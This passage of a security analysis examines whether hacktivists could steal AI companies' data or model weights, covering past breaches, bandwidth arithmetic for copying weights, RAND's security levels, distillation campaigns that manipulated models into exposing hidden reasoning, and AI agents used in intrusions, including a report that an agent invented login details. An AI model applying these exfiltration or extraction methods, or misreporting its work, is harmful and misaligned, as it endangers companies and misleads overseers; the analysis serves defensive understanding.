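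Criminals have continued to attack through AI add-ons without claiming a cause. ComfyUI's account of the October 2025 malware mentions no political message. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes attackers who scan for ComfyUI servers left open to the internet without a login, of which more than 1,000 were visible. If a server has no extension they can exploit, they install a malicious one. The attackers wanted to mine cryptocurrency and relay traffic, so any computer with spare capacity would have suited them.

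Hacktivists usually announce their attacks, so the lack of claims is fairly good evidence that anti-AI intrusions have been rare. It is weaker evidence about attempts, because a group that failed would have little to boast about and a company that stopped an attack might not disclose it. Claims in languages that few security researchers follow could also have gone unnoticed. There is only one known case, and its motive is doubtful, so nobody can calculate a useful rate or say whether the risk is rising. There is much better evidence that companies using AI tools should expect malicious add-ons from ordinary criminals.

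## Whether hacktivists could steal data or model weights

Kramer got into Disney's Slack with an employee's stolen login, which takes different skills from flooding a website with traffic. A thief has to enter the network, gain wider access, find the valuable files and copy them out. Failing at any of these steps can leave the thief with nothing to use, sell or publish.

### What a DDoS group already knows

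Anonymous Sudan showed a little skill at the first step and a lot at the last. Its alleged defacement of a Kenyan local government website would have required unauthorised access. But a public website often runs on its own server that holds no secrets, and one weak password may be enough to change the front page. The group was also good at finding API endpoints from outside, which is useful preparation for a break-in.

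The group had plenty of experience in publicity and bargaining. Its Telegram channels had up to 80,000 subscribers, and its rented servers could have stored stolen files.

There is no public sign that hacktivists who flood websites with traffic could manage the steps between entering a company's network and stealing its data or model weights. They would often need to use one employee's account to gain an administrator's access. They would also need to find the files, which means learning how an unfamiliar network works without setting off an alarm and can take weeks. Attackers don't learn either skill by flooding a website, which alerts the victim within minutes.

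### Anonymous Sudan's claims of stolen data

The US Department of Justice says in the indictment that members claimed to steal data and then demanded money for its return or offered to sell it, but it lists no such theft among the overt acts. The FBI had searched the group's servers, and a proven theft would have strengthened the case, so investigators probably found little to support the claims.

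Some of the group's boasts are also ambiguous. On July 5, 2023, it wrote that it had "reached the backend" of the game League of Legends and could shut down the servers at any time. It may have meant that it had broken in, or only that it had found a server to flood. The second reading is plausible because Ahmed Omer had allegedly used "backend" that May for the server behind an Israeli alert site.

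In the same month, it made its boldest claim, offering to sell the email addresses and passwords of 30 million Microsoft customers for $50,000 and posting a small sample. Microsoft said it had seen no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. A seller can put together such a list from other companies' old leaks, so a sample proves little unless it contains something that only Microsoft would have.

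### Hacktivists who did steal data

Other hacktivists have carried out all five steps. In February 2011, members of Anonymous broke into HBGary Federal, an American security contractor. Its chief executive, Aaron Barr, had told the *Financial Times* that he had identified the collective's leaders. According to a reconstruction by the technology site Ars Technica, the attackers used a flaw in the company's website to copy its scrambled passwords. Barr and another executive had chosen simple passwords and reused them elsewhere. Barr administered the company's email, so his password gave the attackers access to colleagues' mailboxes. They published roughly 70,000 emails.

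The theft from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, took more skill. In July 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher released about 400 gigabytes of its data, including source code and more than a million emails. In an account published the next year, Fisher described spending two weeks finding a previously unknown flaw in a device that connected the company to the internet. Fisher then found unprotected backups, one of which contained an administrator's password. The company kept its source code on a separate network, but Fisher reached it by spying on an employee who used both networks. Fisher estimated that the whole job took about 100 hours. Outsiders can't check every step of this account, but the leaked files show that the theft was real.

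The Belarusian Cyber Partisans formed after their country's disputed presidential election in 2020 and have repeatedly stolen government databases. On July 28, 2025, they and another group, Silent Crow, said they had spent a year inside the network of the Russian airline Aeroflot. They claimed to have copied 22 terabytes of databases, files and emails and destroyed about 7,000 servers. Aeroflot cancelled dozens of flights, and Russian prosecutors confirmed that a hack was responsible. The 22-terabyte figure comes only from the hackers, and Russia's communications regulator said it had no confirmation of a leak.

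The hackers blamed Aeroflot's old software and poor password habits, and said its chief executive had not changed his password in three years. The Russian news outlet The Bell later reported that they had entered through a small software contractor. If that is correct, the hackers might have got in even if Aeroflot's executives had used better passwords.

These cases show that hacktivists can steal data, but they are poor evidence that DDoS groups gradually become thieves. Fisher worked alone and already had advanced skills. The Cyber Partisans include IT professionals and were willing to stay quiet for months. Anonymous did run DDoS attacks, but the few members who broke into HBGary were far more skilled than the many supporters who ran a flooding program.

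### Customer data, internal documents and weights

Thieves have taken all three kinds of material from AI companies, though hacktivists do not seem to have been responsible. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied some API customers' names and email addresses from Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier at the time. The attacker did not get chats, passwords or API keys. Customer data is the easiest of the three to find outside an AI company's network, because suppliers and business customers hold copies.

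The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Internal documents are probably the most useful thing for hacktivists to steal, because supporters can immediately understand an embarrassing email without a technical explanation.

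Documents can also reveal how to build better models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of this knowledge. A company's methods are much harder to protect than its weights because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories, whereas the company can keep its weights in a few places.

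Weights have leaked from smaller companies and from people with legitimate access. In October 2022 someone broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American start-up, and its image-generation models soon appeared online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older language model. Neither model was close to the size or value of today's best, but the cases show that a thief can leak a model without being able to run it, since others can supply the hardware.

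When a company such as Meta or DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, nothing secret is left to steal from that model. A hacktivist might instead sabotage it by posting an altered copy under the company's name.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection's speed. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second, copying it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. These times double if each weight is stored in two bytes. Compressing the model to half a byte per weight halves them but lowers the model's quality somewhat.

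Size alone is not much protection. Disney lost about the same volume of data, and if the Aeroflot hackers really took 22 terabytes over a year, they needed an average of only 5.6 megabits per second. A limit on outbound traffic mainly gives the company more time to notice the theft, and without an alarm, a patient thief can still finish the transfer.

A company also can't limit all its outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second. If a chatbot is writing a million answers at once, each at 100 tokens per second and four bytes per token, the text alone comes to 3.2 gigabits per second. A thief who hid the weights in an extra 1% of traffic would get them all out in less than three days.

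Limits work much better on the individual machines that hold the weights. A server that generates 10,000 tokens per second needs only 0.32 megabits per second to send them, and at that speed copying the model would take about 290 days. The company can set the limit close to what the server normally sends, although engineers still need some way to load new models and make repairs. A thief who controlled many servers could copy a different part of the model from each, so the company also has to monitor the total sent by all its servers. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025.

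None of this does much for documents. A gigabyte of emails would get through a 1-megabit limit in a little over two hours.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

The most widely used threat model for weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. It matches five security levels (SL) to five classes of attacker, which RAND calls "operational capacities" (OC) and defines by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

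| Class | Typical attacker | Approximate resources | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | SL4 |
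| OC5 | The most capable state agencies on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

Hacktivists don't fit neatly into any one row. Anonymous Sudan had about five members and operated for more than a year, which exceeds the limits of OC2, but it did not show the break-in skills expected at OC3. Fisher had the time and budget of OC2 but the ability of a much better-resourced attacker. The Cyber Partisans' year inside Aeroflot looks like OC3. Knowing only that its attackers are hacktivists is therefore little help to a company deciding which level of security it needs.

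SL2 should stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whoever is easiest to break into. RAND includes capable hacker groups among these attackers only when their attacks are untargeted or a low priority. Hacktivists with a grievance against a particular AI company would not move on to an easier victim, so SL2 may not be enough to stop a skilled group.

Each level builds on the one before. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and regular software updates. At SL2 the company keeps weights only on servers, logs sensitive access, tracks copies across its network and pays outsiders to test its defences. SL3 adds interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that some labs still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A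 lab that does this does not meet SL2, however well it guards its data centres.

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 methods, in nine categories, that could help an attacker steal model weights. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Only eight were infeasible for the three least capable classes but feasible for one or both of the two most capable. Many of the rest are fairly ordinary, such as tricking an employee or finding a less secure copy of the data. One example in the report is a $180 USB cable that can take full control of a computer.

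The scores estimate the chance that one method helps an attacker get closer to the weights of an average technology company with only basic security, not the chance of stealing a model. A full theft usually needs several successes in a row. If a group had a 50% chance at each of four steps, it would succeed about 6% of the time. With 20 independent attempts at those odds, it would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, because they face the same defences and a company can learn from the ones it catches.

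### What AI companies promise to stop

Anthropic put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. The standard explicitly aims to protect model weights from hacktivists, criminal gangs, corporate spies and most employees, among others. Anthropic does not promise that it will stop state programmes that specifically target the company, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request lasting access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around the standard, so this list describes the 2025 version.

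Because of the exclusions, the promise covers an outside group that breaks in, but it might not cover an engineer with lasting access who leaks a model for the same political cause. It also might not cover attackers who call themselves hacktivists but work for a government.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. A determined hacktivist group might therefore be able to defeat the recommended protection for some dangerous models, although a company can exceed its minimum.

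The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less specific. It describes kinds of controls, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but doesn't tie them to RAND's levels. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI thinks it could stop a group like the Cyber Partisans. A written standard is also only evidence of what a company intends. To check whether a company meets its standard, outsiders would need details of its defences that no company would want to publish.

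### Copying a model through its answers

An outsider can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the company's network, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes that companies often distil their own models and that some let customers distil them too (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over developers who distil other companies' models without permission. Distillation produces a new model with different weights, though it may be good at the same tasks.

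RAND distinguishes distillation from extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's original weights from its responses. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that this was possible for one layer of each of two small OpenAI models, for less than $20. The attack did not recover a whole model, and OpenAI changed its API after the researchers reported the flaw.

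The 2026 campaigns were much larger. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes a July operation that tried to extract a model's protected reasoning, which users normally can't see. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing the reasoning where they could see it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when the company stopped the operation. Users averaged only four matching prompts each on July 24 and 25, so a limit on each account's usage would probably not have caught them, and OpenAI had to recognise the pattern across accounts.

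An earlier campaign relied on heavier use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, any one of the prompts could look harmless, but the repetition across coordinated accounts revealed the activity. Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Alibaba, of an even larger campaign.

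OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot AI for the core of the July activity, but it published no technical evidence and was not sure that all the accounts were connected. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry said in September that similar American accusations had no factual or legal basis. The suspects are commercial rivals rather than hacktivists.

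Hacktivists could buy accounts on the same grey markets, but they would have more trouble getting a model to train, the hardware to train it and people who knew how. They might also end up with something worse than the models anyone can download for free. Publishing a model's hidden reasoning would suit them better, particularly if it contained something embarrassing about a political subject, and extracting it might take only a few prompts.

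Extracting a model's hidden reasoning has become harder. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The company tested attacks it knew about, so a new method could succeed more often. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning hurts honest customers, who could otherwise use it to notice that an agent is going wrong.

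### Why most groups will probably stick to disruption

A group can announce a DDoS attack the day it happens, but a theft can take months, during which the group has to stay silent, and it may yield nothing. Many groups don't last that long. Data breaches made up only a small share of the hacktivist incidents that ENISA counted.

Hacktivists can also get publicity without stealing anything. Anonymous Sudan got international coverage for a few hours of disruption to ChatGPT, and falsely claiming a theft takes almost no effort. Model weights are especially hard to publicize because a file of a trillion numbers reveals nothing embarrassing by itself, and reporters would need experts to confirm that it was real. The group would also risk a much more serious investigation, and a leaked model might help the companies or governments it opposes.

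This argument is strong for typical groups, but a company has to worry about exceptions. The argument also assumes that a group would have to learn every step itself.

### Insiders, suppliers and bought access

A sympathetic employee may already have the access that an outside group lacks. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Some of the best-known political leaks came from insiders. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of US military and diplomatic documents in 2010. AI companies employ people with strong views about military contracts and the dangers of AI, though very few of them would ever leak a model.

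Insiders are more likely to leak internal documents than model weights. Leaking weights would be hard to justify as whistleblowing, since weights do not reveal wrongdoing and anyone could misuse them. An employee with a conscience would also have safer and more effective options, such as giving a journalist a few documents.

Hacktivists can get around an AI company's strong defences by attacking its suppliers, such as an analytics firm that receives customer records or a contractor that connects to its systems. RAND's list includes attacks through vendors, equipment and outside code. Customer data has already been stolen this way, in the Mixpanel theft. Weights would be harder to reach, unless the supplier runs the model on its own machines.

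Hacktivists can also buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the logins, often for a few thousand dollars or less. A group that charged $1,700 a month for its attack tool could afford that. Most logins on sale are for ordinary companies with weak security, and a buyer would still have to do the difficult work of finding and copying the data or model weights. AI tools might help with some of that work.

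Hacktivists could gain the capabilities they still lack through alliances. Two groups worked together to hack Aeroflot, and pro-Russian personas have published files that military intelligence had stolen. A DDoS group with a large Telegram following could likewise publish files stolen by a more capable partner, and the victim might wrongly conclude that the DDoS group itself had broken in.

These routes make it quite plausible that hacktivists could steal customer data or internal documents, particularly from a small AI company or a supplier. They are much less likely to steal weights from a leading company, because they would need both access to the right machines and a way to move a terabyte of data unnoticed. Weight theft is more likely at a start-up that keeps its only valuable model in the same cloud account as everything else, since one stolen administrator login could be enough to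 copy it.

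## Incident data on AI-assisted attacks by less skilled hackers

Hacktivists who can flood a website with traffic but can't break into a network might now use AI agents to break in. Small teams and lone criminals already use agents this way. But very few of the known users are hacktivists, and tests of how much AI helps novices have produced mixed results.

### Counting published attacks

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 289 published cases from January 2023 to November 17, 2026, in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) explains that the site's creator, a security writer, wanted to know how much attackers really use AI.

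| Year | Published cases | Cases in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 |

The last column covers attacks that AI ran on its own (25 cases) or semi-autonomously (67). In the other 197 cases, AI only assisted a person, for example by writing a phishing email.

The site grades the evidence that attackers used AI. The 146 "confirmed" cases have direct evidence, such as recovered prompts, from the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The 33 "suspected" cases have only weak or second-hand evidence, or the attacker's own claim. The grades don't measure how much AI contributed to the attack, so a confirmed case might have gone the same way without it.

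The list also covers much more than break-ins. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 32 cases from 2023 and 2024 involved faked voices or faces, including a fake kidnapping call.

The site warns that its figures show what people noticed and reported, which may differ from what happened. Only 57 cases were covered by two or more independent publishers. Security firms have also been looking harder for AI, which probably explains part of the rise in the total. The closer scrutiny is a less convincing explanation for the change in AI's role, because anyone who had found an AI running an attack in 2024 would have been eager to publish the finding.

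Miessler also tracks 154 free, open-source programs that direct AI agents in attacks or security tests. Investigators have seen 26 groups use 14 of these programs in real attacks, and have tied seven of the programs to confirmed breaches.

### Cases involving hacktivists

The overview of *AI Hacking Incidents* does not count hacktivists separately. Among the 32 cases from 2023 and 2024, only one title names a group widely known as hacktivist, CyberAv3ngers, which used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers. OpenAI said at the time that the group had gained little it couldn't have got from ordinary tools. The group is also a doubtful example of hacktivism because of its reported links to the Iranian state.

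FunkSec, a ransomware group on the same list, is a borderline case. The security firm Check Point thought the group's members were inexperienced and had used AI to help write their malware. AI may have helped them produce a working program. Some had a background in hacktivism, and some of the data they leaked came from earlier hacktivist campaigns. They seem to have reused it to pad their record.

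Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a clearer case from activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A hacktivist using stolen API keys sustained a campaign against several victims. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

Anthropic is estimating what the hacktivist could have done without AI, and it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the company published no figures on the overall scale of misuse. The case shows that at least one hacktivist has used AI for more than research, but not how many others have tried.

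A campaign against Taiwan that became public in August 2026 might be another example. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* rates a contractor close to the Chinese state or a "patriotic hacker" as the most likely explanation, with direct state sponsorship a close second. Only one firm had published an analysis of the attackers' files, so even the type of attacker is uncertain. There are too few cases, and the motives are too unclear, to calculate a useful rate of AI use among hacktivists.

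### A hundred companies for about $5,000

A criminal ran the best-documented cheap campaign. In October 2026, a researcher at the security firm NorForge searched the internet for control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) reports that more than 20 panels that attackers had probably set up were open to anyone, so the researcher could read the attackers' instructions and watch the agents work.

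The busiest operator wrote in Chinese and mostly targeted online shops. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report, says the agents tried more than 1,200 sites in about three weeks and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per successful break-in, counting failed attempts. The $5,000 total is roughly the price of three one-month subscriptions to Anonymous Sudan's attack tool.

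Reuters identified the victims from the panels and contacted them, but could not establish how much data the hacker took, if any. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the hacked site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a site that an outside supplier ran. Two smaller companies also acknowledged break-ins.

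The total of more than 100 therefore depends largely on the agents' own records, which can be wrong. In its November 2025 report on a Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

The campaign seems harder for a beginner to copy than the operator's instructions suggest, though they were under 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland found signs of an automated system, which someone had to build, that fed targets to the agents after software had checked that the shops accepted orders. Fagerland was also impressed by the agents' work and told Reuters that it was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning that it was beyond novices who run other people's tools.

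All the malicious operators Fagerland found seemed to want money, and none appeared to be political. Hacktivists could use the same free program, however.

### Moving through a network

AI agents can also help an intruder understand an unfamiliar network after the first break-in, a task at which DDoS groups have shown little skill. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an attacker who was querying an internet provider's subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recorded command. The attacker then planted remote-control software on three more servers within 13 minutes. When a login or connection failed, the attacker quickly tried something else.

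Microsoft linked the attack to CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for security testing, but could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work. The case is good evidence that such intrusions can be very fast, but it does not establish that a novice could have carried one out.

Anthropic's report describes two attacks by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a loose group of extortionists. In one, they broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In the other, they went from one stolen developer login to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so its members may have known what to ask for and which files would sell.

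In a third case, the person seems to have mattered more than the AI. A lone Chinese-speaking hacker used a DeepSeek model to scan more than 460 targets and breached at least three organisations, according to CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026). The AI searched for targets and weaknesses on its own, but OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* attributes the confirmed damage to manual work. Investigators discovered the operation because the AI accidentally exposed the hacker's files.

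AI has made some difficult hacking work easier, but the best-documented users include experienced criminals and a Russian espionage team that built its own AI workflows. CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings therefore goes too far in saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals.

### Tests with novices

Incident reports rarely establish how skilled an attacker was beforehand, so controlled tests better measure how much AI helps novices. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such test, which the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. The randomised trial had 157 participants, ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and focused on less skilled attackers.

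The novices in the trial generally struggled even with AI, and almost none solved the harder challenges. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant, although this result does not rule out a modest one.

RAND reached a very different conclusion a few months later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that the AI available in April 2026 made attack skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. The study compared AI agents' performance with humans', which is less direct evidence than a new trial with novices would be, because a novice with a capable agent may still point it at the wrong target or misread its results.

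Hacking contests also suggest that experience helps people use AI well. In capture-the-flag contests, players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on one with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. The agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, while less skilled teams did worse with them. But the organisers, who compared AI-assisted teams with human-only ones, do not seem to have assigned the AI at random, so weak teams may have been especially likely to rely on it.

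*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference. In an in-person contest, experts gave the AI detailed technical instructions. Novices wrote poor prompts, which led to errors and failed tasks.

This problem should shrink as agents need less guidance. A chatbot user has to know what to ask at each step, but the Cairn operator could state a goal and leave the agents running for a day. Both contest reports appeared before RAND's tests of the April agents, and AI companies have released stronger models since, so the older results are weak evidence that novices still gain nothing.

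AI does less to make attackers careful. Many of Cairn's users did not protect their control panels with a login, though they could have. A hacktivist who gets into a company this way might leave investigators an unusually complete record. Careless attackers are also easier to find, so the typical AI-assisted attacker may look less competent than they are.

### Weak websites and well-defended companies

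The Cairn operator broke into about one company for every 12 sites the agents tried, or about 8%. The same agents' chance against OpenAI or Anthropic could differ from this average because some sites are more vulnerable than others. For example, if one site in ten has a weakness that the agents can find, and they find it 80% of the time, their average success rate is 8%, but attempts against the other nine sites will keep failing.

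A criminal can attack whichever shops turn out to be vulnerable. Hacktivists with a grievance against a whole country, as in many of NoName057(16)'s campaigns, can choose targets in much the same way. But a group angry at one AI developer can't switch to an easier target.

Three campaigns against Japanese organisations fit this pattern. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports the security firm TrendAI's conclusion that attackers were still "looking for unlocked doors" but could now try thousands at once. In one campaign, a server still had its default password. The same attackers were looking for AI services whose computing capacity they could use cheaply, so small AI companies with poor security are already among the targets.

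Agents can find new weaknesses as well as known ones. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers' agents took 11 minutes to find a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a free tool for labelling medical images. The US government added the flaw to a list of those that federal agencies must fix. The speed is alarming, but a specialised free tool has probably had far less scrutiny than the systems that guard a leading developer's models.

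Large companies also have neglected systems. When the Cairn agents found no weakness in one big company's main application, they searched for other systems connected to the company and reported breaking into one. An AI developer could be vulnerable in the same way through an old website, though breaking into the website alone would not give an attacker its model weights.

Hacktivists may not need to get that far. A break-in at a minor support site could give them a real screenshot and a few customer names, which would make a false claim of a much larger theft more believable. AI seems more likely to increase break-ins like this than thefts from a developer's best-protected systems.

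### Defenders with the same tools

Companies can use the same agents to find weaknesses before attackers do. Fagerland found a considerable number of apparently legitimate security tests on open Cairn panels. These testers had left details of their clients' weaknesses where attackers could read them.

There is good evidence that AI can find and repair software flaws in a controlled setting. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that do this. Of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted, the finalists found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest did not test whether companies would install the repairs before being attacked.

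AI also helps with investigations. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to analyse data from the Chinese espionage campaign that the company detected in September 2025. This probably saved time, but Anthropic is describing the benefits of its own product and gave no comparison with an investigation done without it.

Attackers can adapt too. In Anthropic's 2026 report, the Russian espionage team used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rebuild it if they had. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but that they can outpace attackers "at least in theory".

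Taking a tool away from everyone may do little to help defenders. The company that owned CyberStrikeAI discontinued it in November 2026 because attackers were abusing it. The attacker in the internet provider case has since switched to a modified version of another tool, ARTEX.

*AI Hacking Incidents* can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because it lists attacks but not the flaws that companies fixed in time. Defensive AI is also likely to help some organizations more than others. A leading AI developer has the staff, source code and computing power to test its own systems constantly, while a small shop may not know it has a weakness or have anyone to fix it.
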